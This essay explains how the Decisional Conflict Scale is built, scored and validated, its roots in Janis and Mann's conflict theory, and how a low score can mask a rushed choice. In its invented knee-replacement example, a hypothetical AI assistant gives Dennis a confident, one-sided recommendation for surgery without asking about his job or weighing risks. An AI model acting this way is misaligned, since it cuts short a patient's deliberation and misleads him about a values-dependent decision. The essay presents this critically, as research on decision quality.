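# Decisional conflict and certainty scales, and the risk of closing a decision too early

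## What do these scales ask, and how could a low score mislead?

The Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) is a questionnaire that measures how certain, well informed, clear about what matters and well supported a person feels when facing a choice. Researchers use it mainly with patients who are choosing between treatments or deciding about a screening test. O'Connor (1993) defines decisional conflict in the scale's *User Manual* as uncertainty about which course of action to take. People experiencing it waver, put the decision off, worry aloud about the harm each option might do and sometimes begin to question their own values. O'Connor expects more conflict when outcomes are risky, when much is at stake, or when every option means giving up something the person wants.

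The full version has 16 items, most commonly presented as statements to agree or disagree with. They include "I know the risks and side effects of each option", "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me" (on values) and "I feel sure about what to choose" (on certainty). Stronger agreement gives a lower score, so a low score indicates little conflict. OHRI's *Decisional Conflict Scale*, the web page through which the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute distributes the questionnaire, also offers shorter versions, including the SURE test, a screen of four yes/no questions for everyday clinical use. The page describes the scale as a measure of "personal perceptions", and patients can strongly agree that they know the risks without having to name one.

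The scale suits preference-sensitive decisions, in which no option is better for everyone and the best one depends on what the person values. Knee replacement for osteoarthritis, the wearing down of the cartilage in the joint, is such a decision, whereas taking antibiotics for bacterial meningitis is not. *Osteoarthritis of the knee*, from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (2022), compares the operation with exercise therapy, painkillers and other treatment without surgery. Of 100 people who have a knee replaced, 70 to 90 get marked relief from pain and much better function, while 15 to 20 still have symptoms such as pain or an unstable joint. Between 5 and 10 of every 100 artificial joints need replacing within ten years, and the risk is higher for younger patients. Treatment without surgery relieves pain and improves function in 50 to 80 of 100 people, and about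 70 can put off an operation by at least two years. They can still have the operation later. An artificial knee is poorly suited to jobs that involve a lot of kneeling or crouching. Two people with identical X-rays could therefore reasonably choose different treatments.

The German document is a decision aid, which is a leaflet, video, website or program that sets out options and outcomes and helps people weigh them. According to NHS England's *Why decision support tools?*, such tools do not put one option ahead of the others or try to influence the choice. The Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) covers 209 trials of these aids, with 107,698 participants. In each trial, researchers had to decide what would count as helping.

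### Choices without an answer key

Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, argue against judging a decision by the patient's later health. Decision aids deal with choices in which there is usually no clearly superior option, so the result can't show which choice was correct. Patients also differ in which trade-offs they would accept. Some turn down chemotherapy because avoiding its side effects matters more to them than living somewhat longer, and a measure that counted only survival would rate their decision as poor. Luck also affects results. Sepucha and colleagues compare many of these decisions to a bet, which should be judged by its odds and not by its result. If a patient weighs an operation sensibly and then suffers a severe complication, the decision was still reasonable, though the hospital should look at how it performs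 the operation.

Disappointing results are common enough for this to matter. For *Chronic pain after primary total and medial unicompartmental knee arthroplasty for osteoarthritis* (2025), Laigaard, Aljuboori and colleagues surveyed Danish patients about a year after surgery. Of the 1,803 respondents with a total knee replacement, 25% had moderate to severe pain in the treated knee (an average of 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 10), yet 86% said they would have the operation again. Since 456 respondents had that much pain and only 261 did not answer yes, at least 195 of those in pain would still choose surgery. A researcher who graded decisions by pain would still count all 456 as failures.

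Asking people afterwards is also a problem, because by then they know how things went. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* reviews research finding that people often judge a decision by its outcome. For example, volunteers in a clinical trial may think more highly of their decision to join if they received the treatment they had hoped for, according to *Making a decision about trial participation*. Both papers describe proposals to assess the decision process separately from the outcome.

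Such an assessment should capture deliberation, which means considering the options, their consequences and one's own values before choosing. In *(Re)Conceptualising 'good' proxy decision-making for research*, deliberation includes imagining "what if" scenarios, working out preferences and predicting later feelings such as regret. Determination, the act of settling on an option, comes after deliberation.

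Researchers can't watch a patient do this, but they can ask about it, in nearly the same words whether the choice concerns a knee or a prostate. *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* records the complaint that it makes little sense for process measures to rate a decision without regard to the person's own goals and standards. Self-report partly addresses this complaint. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) found that 72 of 135 decision-aid trials used the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS).

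Sepucha and colleagues treat feeling informed and being informed as separate aims of a decision aid, and they want researchers to measure the second with questions that have right and wrong answers. They also want researchers to check whether the option chosen fits what the patient cares about. Of the 49 trials that Trenaman and colleagues examined in detail, 36 measured knowledge and only 12 measured the fit between values and choice. Sprosen, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care*, examined 16 systematic reviews and found no consensus on how to define or measure an informed choice.

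### Two routes to feeling sure

Patients can now discuss such choices with an AI system, and researchers have begun to use the DCS in studies of these systems. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* (Tundealao, Heidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot, built on the language model GPT-4, that guides cancer survivors through a decision about genetic testing. Decisional conflict was among the outcomes measured in a small randomised trial of the chatbot. The same questionnaire could be used to evaluate a reflection assistant, an AI system meant to help people work out what they want without choosing for them.

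General-purpose chatbots will do this on request, but they will also choose for the user. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests that treat the AI as a strategist, which lays out options and consequences, from requests that treat it as a decision-maker. They analysed chat histories from December 2022 to August 2026 that 52 American users had donated. Over time, the same users' personal questions included a growing share of requests for a decision and a shrinking share of requests for options. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters.

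Ruth and Dennis are invented patients. Both are 61, work as gardeners, and have had a painful knee for two years despite exercises and painkillers. A surgeon has offered each of them a knee replacement. Each spends an evening discussing it with an AI assistant and ends up feeling sure about having the operation.

Ruth asks what usually happens to people in her position. She learns that 15 to 20 in 100 still have symptoms afterwards, that a joint fitted at her age may wear out in her lifetime, and that kneeling for a living will be difficult. She pauses at the last point because she had expected to go back to work as before. The assistant asks what she would miss most, and she takes some time to think. She would lose perhaps four years of paid gardening, which she can afford. She currently can't sleep through the night or walk as far as her daughter's house. She considers another year of exercises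 but is not willing to wait. By the end of the evening her doubts have gone because she has dealt with their causes.

Dennis describes his knee and asks whether he should have the operation. In a friendly, well-organised and confident reply, the assistant tells him that knee replacement is a proven procedure, that serious complications are rare, that most patients are satisfied, and that with his history surgery is clearly the right next step. Dennis has been dreading this decision for months and is relieved to have it over with. Neither he nor the assistant, which does not know what he does for a living, mentions kneeling.

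Dennis settled on an answer and stopped considering alternatives before he had weighed the relevant information and values, which is called premature closure. People differ in how much they want a definite answer rather than continued uncertainty (their need for cognitive closure), but his relief is easy to understand.

The next day both fill in the DCS. Ruth agrees that she knows the risks, that she is clear about which benefits matter most to her, and that she feels sure. Dennis agrees too, because he has read that complications are rare, wants the pain to stop, and feels sure. Both answer honestly, and their scores could easily be the same.

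The statement about risks might make Dennis stop and think. If he tried to list the risks and could not, he would have to disagree with the statement, and his score would rise. But he would first have to notice the gap in his own thinking, and there is some evidence that people often do not. In *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2025), 40 adults wrote about a big life decision, such as whether to have children or move to another city, with a chatbot that only introduced the topic and encouraged detail. Coders sorted their thoughts into seven categories, including feelings, difficulties and other people's perspectives. Participants covered an average of 3.2 categories, and about 80% elaborated on fewer than half of their thoughts. Yet they rated their own reflection at 3.9 out of 5 for breadth and 4.0 for depth.

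These were not DCS ratings, and nobody knows how many of the seven categories a good decision needs, so one cannot read the difference as a measured error. The explanations people gave for their ratings are more informative. Only a few people mentioned anything they might have left out, although 80% said they would have liked the chatbot's help, mainly to find thoughts they had overlooked.

Dennis's decision may still be a good one. He chose what Ruth chose, and it may suit him. Relying on someone else's judgement can also be sensible. In HEXI's *Making decisions about knee replacement as an older person with multiple conditions*, an Oxford collection of patients' experiences, trust in the surgeon and the hospital is one of the things people weigh. But Dennis's certainty came from the assistant's assured recommendation, and he might well have felt just as sure if it had recommended another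 year of exercises in the same tone. Cheng and colleagues worry about cases like this. They argue that a confident, specific answer to a question about values reduces uncertainty in the moment and may cut short the thinking that would otherwise have followed, though they did not measure whether it does.

### Deliberating well and staying torn

A high score can also mislead. Joan, a third gardener with the same knee problem, asks the assistant everything Ruth asked and takes in the same answers. Unlike Ruth, she has no savings and needs to keep working. Pain also keeps her from sleeping. She knows what she would lose either way, and she is still torn after the conversation. She cannot honestly agree that she feels sure, so her score may well be higher than Dennis's.

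O'Connor attributes decisional conflict to the difficulty inherent in the decision, and says that being uninformed, unclear about one's values or poorly supported makes it worse. Information and guidance can remove the part of the conflict that they address. The rest of Joan's conflict comes from having to choose between her income and her sleep, and better information from a leaflet or assistant can't remove it. Sprosen and colleagues quote one definition of an informed decision that requires patients to be aware of the nature of the conflict in the decision. Joan meets that requirement, but Dennis doesn't because he no longer sees any conflict.

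Joan doesn't have to hurry. *Osteoarthritis of the knee* advises people who are still unsure to take the time they need, and she could still choose surgery after more exercise therapy. Yet in a trial that counted every drop in decisional conflict as an improvement, Dennis's conversation could be rated above hers.

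## What theory of decision making is the scale built on?

The Decisional Conflict Scale takes its central idea from the conflict theory of decision making, which the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. They argued that important decisions cause stress, and that stress changes how carefully people think. Most theories of the time instead described a decision maker who calculates coolly, within the limits of memory and time. Tait explains in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (1986) that Janis and Mann based their theory on research into how people react to warnings of floods, air raids, severe illness and other threats to life. They then extended it to any decision that worries the person making it.

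They defined decisional conflict as "simultaneous opposing tendencies" to accept and to reject a course of action. A gardener who wants a new knee but dreads losing her livelihood has this kind of conflict. The stress it causes depends on how many goals she expects the decision to leave unmet and how much those goals matter to her.

### Four questions and five ways of coping

According to Janis and Mann, people cope with this stress in one of five ways, depending on how they answer four questions. Are the risks serious if I stay as I am? Are they serious if I change? Can I realistically hope to find a better solution? Is there enough time to look for one?

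A man whose knee aches only after a long walk might see no serious risk in carrying on with painkillers, so he does so without considering other options. Janis and Mann call this unconflicted adherence. *Coping Patterns in Decision Making*, a University of Calgary handout for students choosing a career, associates the pattern with complacency, little anxiety and inattention to signs that the choice is a poor one.

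If the knee gets worse, carrying on starts to look risky, and he has to decide whether changing is risky too. If he thinks it isn't, he makes an unconflicted change. He takes the most obvious new option, or the one that others recommend most strongly, and does not check the rest. Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues describe this pattern in *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (2020).

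Conflict becomes severe when every option threatens a serious loss. A person who has given up hope of finding a better option turns to defensive avoidance and avoids whatever brings the anxiety back. She may put the decision off, hand it to someone else, or bolster one option by exaggerating its advantages and playing down its drawbacks until it seems the obvious choice.

A person who still has hope but thinks time is running out becomes hypervigilant. They are very anxious, look briefly at the most obvious options and take the first that seems to offer a way out. If they believe there is enough time, they can instead be vigilant, searching carefully and weighing the options without bias before they choose.

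Janis and Mann therefore expected people to think most carefully under moderate stress, because people with very little stress have no reason to search and people with extreme stress search badly.

Dennis, who took the AI assistant's word on surgery, fits two of these patterns. His months of dread suggest defensive avoidance. The assistant's reply then gave him a strong recommendation and no reason to think that changing was risky, so in one evening he moved to unconflicted change without ever being vigilant.

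### The seven criteria of vigilance

Janis and Mann define vigilance by what a person does before choosing. To the best of their ability, a vigilant decision maker:

1. looks at a wide range of options;
2. considers all the goals that the choice affects, and the values it involves;
3. weighs what they know about the drawbacks and risks of each option, as well as the benefits;
4. searches hard for new information that would help in judging the options;
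5. takes in new information and expert opinion, even when it counts against the option they first preferred;
6. goes back over the good and bad consequences of every known option before the final choice, including options they had ruled out;
7. plans in detail how to carry out the decision, and what to do if a known risk comes about.

Janis and Mann suggest imagining a rating from zero to ten for each criterion. Ruth would score high on most of them. She let the news about kneeling count against the operation, and she reconsidered another year of exercises. Her weak point is planning, because she has not thought about what she will do if the operation leaves her with symptoms. Dennis would score close to zero on several criteria.

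As Tait points out, it is not clear from the list how a vigilant person is supposed to get from all this information to a choice. The list also contains nothing about how certain the person should feel at the end.

### Which patterns end in a low score?

The DCS, when given after a decision aid, shows only how patients feel at that point. The table shows what one would expect from conflict theory for people who reached that point in different ways.

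| Pattern | Search for information | Conflict the person feels |
|---|---|---|
| Unconflicted adherence | None | Low |
| Unconflicted change | Little | Low |
| Defensive avoidance, with bolstering | Biased towards one option | High at first, lower once bolstering works |
| Hypervigilance | Hurried and shallow | Very high |
| Vigilance | Thorough | Moderate during the search, often lower afterwards |

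A low score could come from a patient who never looked beyond painkillers, one who followed a confident recommendation, one who talked herself into an operation, or Ruth. A high score is ambiguous too, since a panicking patient and one halfway through a careful search would both report a lot of conflict.

Bolstering is a particular problem for a questionnaire like the DCS because it changes the beliefs that patients report. Someone who has played down the risks of surgery will sincerely say that she is clear about the best choice. Tait cites an experiment in which Mann, Janis and Chaplin (1969) found that people can begin to bolster a preferred option before committing to it. Collecting scores before patients commit would therefore not remove the problem.

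### How conflict became a diagnosis

O'Connor took the concept of decisional conflict from Janis and Mann, as refined by the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association. A nursing diagnosis is a standard name for a problem that nurses can recognise in a patient and act on. Each diagnosis has a list of signs, which for decisional conflict include wavering, delay and physical tension.

Janis and Mann would interpret some of these signs differently. They too would see delay as a warning, because it can be a form of defensive avoidance. But a patient who reconsiders an option she had ruled out is following their sixth criterion, and a nurse could easily record this as wavering.

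The Ottawa Decision Support Framework, the model behind the Ottawa decision aids, treats decisional conflict as an unresolved need that harms the quality of a decision. OHRI's *Conceptual Framework Underlying Ottawa Patient Decision Aids* lists it alongside gaps in knowledge, unrealistic expectations, unclear values and lack of support. According to OHRI, patients whose needs remain unresolved are more likely to delay the decision, regret it and blame the practitioner if things go badly. In Janis and Mann's theory, a moderate amount of conflict could also do good by giving people a reason to search, but the Ottawa list includes conflict only as something to resolve.

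There are good reasons to treat it this way in a hospital. Janis and Mann also thought that extreme stress spoils decisions, and some patients are extremely stressed. Tait quotes a 1980 review of their book by Aldag, who counted people awaiting major surgery among the cases for which the theory had solid evidence. Calming a patient who is close to panic could make her more vigilant.

The Ottawa remedies also have a lot in common with vigilance. OHRI recommends addressing the causes of conflict that can be changed. Practitioners give patients the probabilities of each outcome, describe what the outcomes are like to live with, ask how much each one matters, and guide patients through the steps of deliberation. A patient who does all of this will have met several of the seven criteria, and her conflict may fall as a result.

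The framework considers more than felt conflict. OHRI also counts a "polarized leaning toward an option" as an unresolved need, and its sample decision aid ends with a knowledge test as well as the SURE test. A counsellor who used the whole framework might well notice that Dennis had leaned hard towards surgery after hearing one side of the case, which would not be apparent in a trial that reported only his DCS score.

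### Does the theory hold up?

Janis and Mann claim that vigilant decisions turn out better and that moderate stress makes people most vigilant. Researchers can test these claims separately.

Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from foreign policy. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how American presidents handled 19 crises after the Second World War. They checked each case for seven symptoms of defective decision making taken from the 1977 theory. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. Crises in which the decision making showed many symptoms tended to end worse on both counts.

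Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, re-examined the best-documented of these cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. After new evidence came to light, he concluded that the original study's sources were incomplete, and he questioned its conclusions and its criteria for a good process. His objection also applies to the other 18 cases, whose records are unlikely to be more reliable than those of the best-documented one.

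A later study with more cases nevertheless found a similar link. For *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), Schafer and Crichlow coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993, and 21 foreign policy experts judged the results. Outcomes were related to how a group handled information and how it was organised. Stress and time limits made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well the group handled information. These findings support the claim about vigilance and count against the claim about stress. But they come from group decisions by governments, so they may not apply to one patient deciding what to do about a sore knee.

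The predicted curve has some support elsewhere. Tait describes a study by Brecher (1979) of Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973, in which two coders analysed accounts of how the leaders had considered their alternatives. The leaders took more care as stress rose to a moderate level and less when it became intense. But in her 1986 review, Tait found only one study that had set out to test the model, and that study did not manage to test it. Its researchers interviewed 230 people living at three distances from Mount St Helens while the volcano threatened to erupt. They expected those living closer to see more danger, but the groups saw the same risk, so the researchers could not compare people who perceived different levels of danger.

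Tait then ran her own test, sending questionnaires to about 950 manufacturing companies in Michigan. Of the 438 that replied, 263 had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. About half of the respondents from these companies were presidents or chief executives. They rated how stressful, rushed, risky and important the decision had been. They also reported how many alternative sites they had considered, how many features of the sites they had researched, and how far they had estimated the risks and costs and re-examined the alternatives.

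Only the number of alternatives considered followed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Executives under low stress had considered 3.2 sites on average, those under moderate stress 3.7 and those under high stress 2.9, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Estimating risks and re-examining alternatives increased steadily with stress. Research into the features of the sites had no clear relation to stress, but it was the only one of the four activities associated with more accurate judgements, which Tait checked against published data for 130 companies. None of the four was associated with greater satisfaction.

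Tait's results also suggest that vigilance may not be a single thing. The four activities were only slightly correlated, so an executive who looked at many sites was not much more likely than others to have estimated the risks carefully. Doing more of an activity isn't always better. She suggests that some highly stressed executives may have gone over hopeless alternatives again and again, which would only have delayed the decision.

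Tait's stress scale was meant to include a question about lack of confidence in finding the best solution, but she dropped it because it had almost no correlation with the other items. Its correlation with felt stress was 0.01. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single question about a remembered business decision, but being unsure and being stressed may be quite different states. Janis and Mann's curve is about stress, while the DCS measures how sure people are, so a middling DCS score doesn't necessarily indicate the moderate stress that was supposed to make people search.

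Tait acknowledges that the study has serious limits. The executives described their own behaviour up to five years after the decision, when they already knew how it had turned out. Choosing a factory site may never produce the panic that Janis and Mann had in mind, so she may have measured only the middle of the curve. She also doubts whether anyone can test the full theory, because the four defective patterns are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour and an experimenter could not ethically put people under extreme stress.

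Although the predicted curve did not hold, a low score is no easier to interpret. In Tait's survey, the least stressed executives estimated risks and re-examined their alternatives least. These results give no sign that people who feel untroubled while deciding think most carefully, whether careful thinking peaks at moderate stress or keeps rising with stress.

Vigilance may not suit every decision. In an experiment with a task that resembled real working conditions, participants who made hypervigilant decisions did better than those who made vigilant ones. When there is no time for a full analysis, a quick scan of the options may be the sensible method. Most people considering a knee replacement have months to decide, so they have time to be vigilant.

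### A questionnaire about coping

Mann and three colleagues published a questionnaire in 1997 to measure the pattern rather than the amount of conflict. UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire*, a reference page from a Canadian business school, lists its four scales: vigilance, hypervigilance, procrastination and buck-passing (leaving decisions to others). The questionnaire has 22 statements, such as "I like to consider all of the alternatives" and "I prefer to leave decisions to others". People mark each one as true for them, sometimes true or not true.

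Filipe and colleagues gave a Portuguese version to 523 adults. Vigilance had the highest average score of the four scales. People who scored high on it tended to think of themselves as good decision makers and be more satisfied with their lives, whereas high scores on the other three scales went with lower satisfaction and more negative feelings. These are correlations between self-reports, and nobody checked whether the vigilant people had made better choices.

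The questionnaire has another drawback for judging a decision aid or an AI assistant. Its statements are about how someone usually decides, and a normally careful person may still rush one decision about a knee. It also covers the calm patterns poorly. Mann and his colleagues thought that buck-passing and procrastination could stand in for unconflicted adherence, and a rationalisation scale for unconflicted change. The final version has no rationalisation scale, so no scale covers a patient who simply accepts a strong recommendation, as Dennis did.

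## How is the Decisional Conflict Scale built, scored and validated?

Unlike the Melbourne questionnaire, the DCS is about a particular decision. The patient first ticks the option they prefer, or "unsure", and answers the remaining items with that option in mind. The first answer does not count towards the score, so patients who lean towards opposite treatments can score the same.

### Sixteen items and a formula

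The scored items are 16 statements in five groups, called subscales. For each statement the patient chooses "strongly agree" (0), "agree" (1), "neither agree nor disagree" (2), "disagree" (3) or "strongly disagree" (4). O'Connor gives this formula for the total:

Score = (sum of the 16 answers ÷ 16) × 25

Dividing by 16 gives the average answer, and multiplying by 25 converts it to a scale from 0 (no decisional conflict) to 100 (extremely high decisional conflict). Researchers score each subscale the same way, using its three or four items.

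The table shows what Dennis might have answered if he had filled in the scale on the morning before he talked to the AI assistant about his knee.

| Subscale | What the statements cover | Dennis's answers | Subscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Knowing the options, the benefits of each, and the risks and side effects of each | 2, 2, 2 | 50.0 |
| Values clarity | Being clear which benefits matter most, which risks matter most, and whether benefits or risks matter more | 2, 3, 3 | 66.7 |
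| Support | Having enough support from others, no pressure from them, and enough advice | 1, 1, 2 | 33.3 |
| Uncertainty | Being clear about the best choice, feeling sure what to choose, finding the decision easy | 3, 3, 3 | 75.0 |
| Effective decision | Having made an informed choice that shows what is important, expecting to stick with it, being satisfied | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 50.0 |

The answers add up to 35, which gives an average of 2.19 and a score of 54.7. Dennis had not chosen yet, so he could only tick the middle box for the last four statements. Researchers often leave those four out when patients are still undecided. His answers to the other 12 give a score of 56.3, which is nearly the same.

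The next day he agrees with all 16 statements. His answers add up to 16, so his score is 25, a fall of almost 30 points. Ruth, who weighed the choice much more carefully, gives the same answers and also scores 25.

Because the formula adds up all the items, a reassuring answer to one item can offset a worrying answer to another. A patient who strongly disagrees that she knows the risks, but strongly agrees with the other 15 statements, has a total of 4 and a score of 6.25. In a trial that reported only the total, she would appear among the least conflicted patients.

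### Agreement always lowers the score

Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire because agreeing is polite or quick. Every statement in the current version is worded so that agreeing lowers the score, so these people look as if they have resolved their conflict.

EMERGE, a collection of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, reproduces the scale's original wording, in which agreeing with five of the 16 statements meant more conflict. These included "This decision is hard for me to make" and "I feel pressure from others in making this decision". Researchers reversed the scores for these five items before adding up the total. Someone who answered "agree" to every statement would have scored 40.6 on the present 0-to-100 range, because the contradictory answers would have partly cancelled out. The current version rewords these items, for example as "This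 decision is easy for me to make" and "I am choosing without pressure from others", so the same person now scores 25. Hurried readers misread reversed statements, but including them lets researchers spot someone who is ticking the same column throughout.

In practice, people often agree with the scale's items. Naye, Sasseville and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement properties of the decisional conflict scale*, analysed answers from 1,103 English-speaking Canadians with chronic non-cancer pain about the most difficult decision they had faced in their care. Even so, more than 60% chose one of the two agreement options and fewer than 5% chose disagreement. On every item except the one about the decision being easy, 16% to 30% strongly agreed.

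Naye and colleagues offer several possible reasons. People may have adapted to years of care, given the answers they thought were desirable, or made sense of the decision afterwards. The statements are also absolute, which leaves little room for someone who is mostly sure. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and some of these people may simply have had little conflict.

A constant tendency to agree would lower scores by about the same amount before and after using a decision aid, and would affect both groups in a randomised trial, so it would not make the aid look better than it is. It would make improvement harder to detect, as Naye and colleagues point out, because scores that start near the bottom of the scale can't fall much further. The comparison would be biased, however, if the intervention itself made patients more inclined to agree. A patient who has just had a pleasant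 conversation with a helpful assistant may well be more inclined to agree than one who has read a leaflet.

### The other versions

Besides the SURE test for clinics, the manual includes two more versions for research. One turns the 16 statements into questions, such as "Do you feel sure about what to choose?", with the answers "yes", "probably yes", "unsure", "probably no" and "no". It is scored the same way as the original. O'Connor describes this format as easier to answer, but it was the least tested of the three research versions when she last updated the manual in 2010.

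The other is a 10-item version for people with limited reading skills. It offers only "yes" (0), "unsure" (2) and "no" (4), and researchers divide the sum by 10 instead of 16. It has no effective decision subscale, and it doesn't ask whether the decision is easy or whether the benefits or the risks matter more. Losing the question about benefits and risks matters for a choice like knee replacement, which depends mostly on that comparison. The scoring is also coarser, since changing one answer from "unsure" to "yes" lowers the score by 5 points, while a one-step change on the full scale is worth about 1.6.

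The full version may not be too hard to read. Pozzar, Berry and Hong (2019), in *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales*, put it at a US eighth-grade reading level, but Naye and colleagues got 3.6 with a standard readability formula. Such formulas count syllables and words per sentence. "I am clear about which risks and side effects matter most" is short and uses easy words, but answering it still takes some thought.

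*Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (Garvelink, Boland and colleagues, 2019), the first part of an anniversary review, covers 394 articles published between 1995 and early 2015. About three quarters of the studies used the original scale, and 59% used the scale to evaluate some form of decision support. More than half were about treatment, and cancer was the most common setting. By then the scale had been translated into 13 languages.

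### What the first validation showed

Most later users of the scale rely on O'Connor's *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995). She tested the scale with 909 people deciding about flu vaccination or breast cancer screening.

Some of them answered again two weeks later, and the correlation between their two scores, called test-retest reliability, was 0.81. A correlation of 1 would mean the first score predicted the second perfectly, and 0 would mean it didn't help predict the second at all. For a state of mind that can change within two weeks, 0.81 is high. But people's scores may still have changed, because the correlation would be the same if everybody's score had dropped by 20 points. The test-retest correlation was lower, at 0.528, for a Mandarin version tested in *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric assessment of the statement format Decisional Conflict Scale*, which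 used online surveys about imagined decisions.

The 1995 study also reported internal consistency of 0.78 to 0.92. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far the answers to different items rise and fall together. In its simplest form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them,

alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Researchers generally accept alpha values above 0.70. Alpha increases with the number of items, so longer scales reach this threshold more easily. If the average correlation between items is 0.42, 16 items give an alpha of 0.92 and three items give only 0.68.

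A high alpha shows that answers to the items are correlated, but the correlation could come from a habit of answering. If some patients agree with every statement while others choose the middle column throughout, the items will correlate almost perfectly. This would have lowered alpha under the original wording, which had five reversed statements, but it raises alpha under the current wording. The alphas of 0.95 and above in some recent studies are therefore less reassuring than they look.

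For the known-groups test, O'Connor compared groups whose scores should differ if the scale works. People who firmly intended to accept or decline the vaccine or the screening scored differently from those who were unsure. People who had accepted or rejected the vaccine also scored differently from those who had put the decision off. If the groups did not truly differ, results like these would occur by chance in fewer than 2 in 10,000 studies.

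This is good evidence that the scale measures how settled people are. But the settled group in each comparison included people who had made opposite choices, and O'Connor did not separate them by how carefully they had decided. Dennis would have been in the settled group, and his low score would have counted as evidence for the scale. Scores correlated only weakly with results on a knowledge test (−0.16).

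O'Connor called for validation with harder decisions and for tests of whether the scale picks up change. Her manual reports later results on change as effect sizes, which are differences between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of the spread in people's scores). In studies that measured people before and after decision support, the total score improved by 0.4 to 1.2 standard deviations, which would be 8 to 24 points if the standard deviation were 20. When researchers compared two kinds of support, the total differed by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, so the scale is better at showing that people felt better after support than at showing which kind of support was better. The informed subscale distinguished between kinds of support most consistently, while the effect on the uncertainty subscale was sometimes as small as 0.06.

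### Which items do the work?

Alpha describes a whole set of items. Pozzar and colleagues used item response theory to examine each item separately. The method estimates each person's level of conflict from all their answers, then measures how the answers to each item change as conflict rises. An item discriminates well if people with slightly more conflict answer it clearly differently from people with slightly less.

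The data came from two trials of a decision aid for men with early prostate cancer. In one, 473 men who had not begun treatment completed the first 12 items of the full scale. In the other, 365 men completed the 10-item version. The items about knowing the benefits and knowing the risks gave the most information about a man's level of conflict. Most items had discrimination values between 1.6 and 3.8, but those for having enough support and choosing without pressure were only 0.89 and 0.68.

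The support subscale also had poor internal consistency, with an alpha of 0.57 in the full version and 0.34 in the 10-item version. All the other subscales reached at least 0.85. When the researchers merged the first trial's five answer options into three to imitate the shorter version, alpha for support fell to 0.40. In *The influence of spirituality on decision-making in palliative care outpatients*, a study of 95 patients, it was 0.415. These alphas may be low partly because nearly everyone says they are well supported, and items that hardly vary can't vary together. But in that case the subscale is still of little use. In both three-option formats, even men with severe conflict were likely to say that they had enough support and were under no pressure.

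The weakness of the item on pressure makes the scale less useful for judging AI assistants, because none of the other 15 items covers undue influence. The item refers to pressure "from others". Dennis didn't feel pressured by a friendly answer to his own question, and he might not count a chatbot among those "others".

Pozzar and colleagues also found that fewer answer options make the scale less precise at very low and very high levels of conflict. The full version was precise from far below the average level of conflict to far above it. The 10-item version was precise only in the middle of the range, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing between patients who already report little conflict, as many do after using a decision aid.

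### One dimension or five?

The original scale had three parts, which covered uncertainty, its causes and the perceived quality of the decision. The part on causes was later split into being informed, being clear about values and being supported, which made five parts in total. Researchers have since used factor analysis, which looks for sets of items whose answers vary together, to check whether patients' answers fall into these five groups.

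How the items group together varies with the respondents and the language. Cancer patients' answers to the Dutch and French versions fell into four groups of items. Italian cancer patients' answers fell into three, one of which combined the statements on information and values. Researchers testing the Mandarin version recovered five groups only after removing three items. Pozzar and colleagues cite two teams who found that the support items were scattered across several groups or fitted into none.

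In the large Canadian survey, the five subscales were too alike to count as separate measurements. Naye and colleagues specified the subscales in advance and tested how well they reproduced the pattern of answers. The model met two of their four benchmarks for a good fit, just missed a third and clearly missed the other, and they judged the fit good overall. But every pair of subscales had a correlation above 0.85, so people who felt informed almost always felt clear, supported and certain as well. The researchers therefore recommend using only the total score. They found a similar result with 270 French speakers in *Measurement Properties and Cross-Cultural Invariance of the French Decisional Conflict Scale*.

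These correlations may be so high because the feelings really do go together, as the Ottawa framework would predict, since information and support make people more certain. Or people may answer all the items according to how comfortable they feel with the decision overall. If so, Dennis's relief would improve his informed subscore even though he had learned very little. Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce the same correlations.

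Timing may also have contributed, because the Canadians were recalling a past decision, and people may remember the separate sources of their conflict less distinctly once they have decided. Among the prostate patients, who were still deciding, the correlations between subscales ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the Canadian ones are corrected for measurement error, which raises them. Still, the subscales may be more distinct while people are deciding, which is when a counsellor would want to know whether a patient lacks information or support.

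In the Canadian survey, the scale worked in much the same way for men and women, for older and younger people, and for people with different levels of education and health literacy. A difference in scores between such groups is therefore unlikely to come from their reading the statements differently. The survey did not examine whether the same is true of people who have talked to a persuasive assistant and people who haven't.

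### Where 25 and 37.5 come from

O'Connor associates scores below 25 with carrying out a decision, and scores above 37.5 with delaying it or feeling unsure about carrying it out. Pozzar and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1998 trial in which O'Connor and others tested a decision aid for women considering hormone therapy after the menopause.

Older papers score the items from 1 to 5 and report the average. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 converts that average to the newer scale, so the cut-offs of 25 and 37.5 correspond to 2.0 and 2.5. Someone who answers "agree" to every item scores at the lower cut-off, and the upper one is halfway between "agree" and the neutral answer. Both are round numbers on the old scale, which suggests that they are convenient landmarks more than precise thresholds. If Dennis, who scored exactly 25, changed one "agree" to "strongly agree", his score would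 drop to 23.4 and he would join the people who are likely to go ahead.

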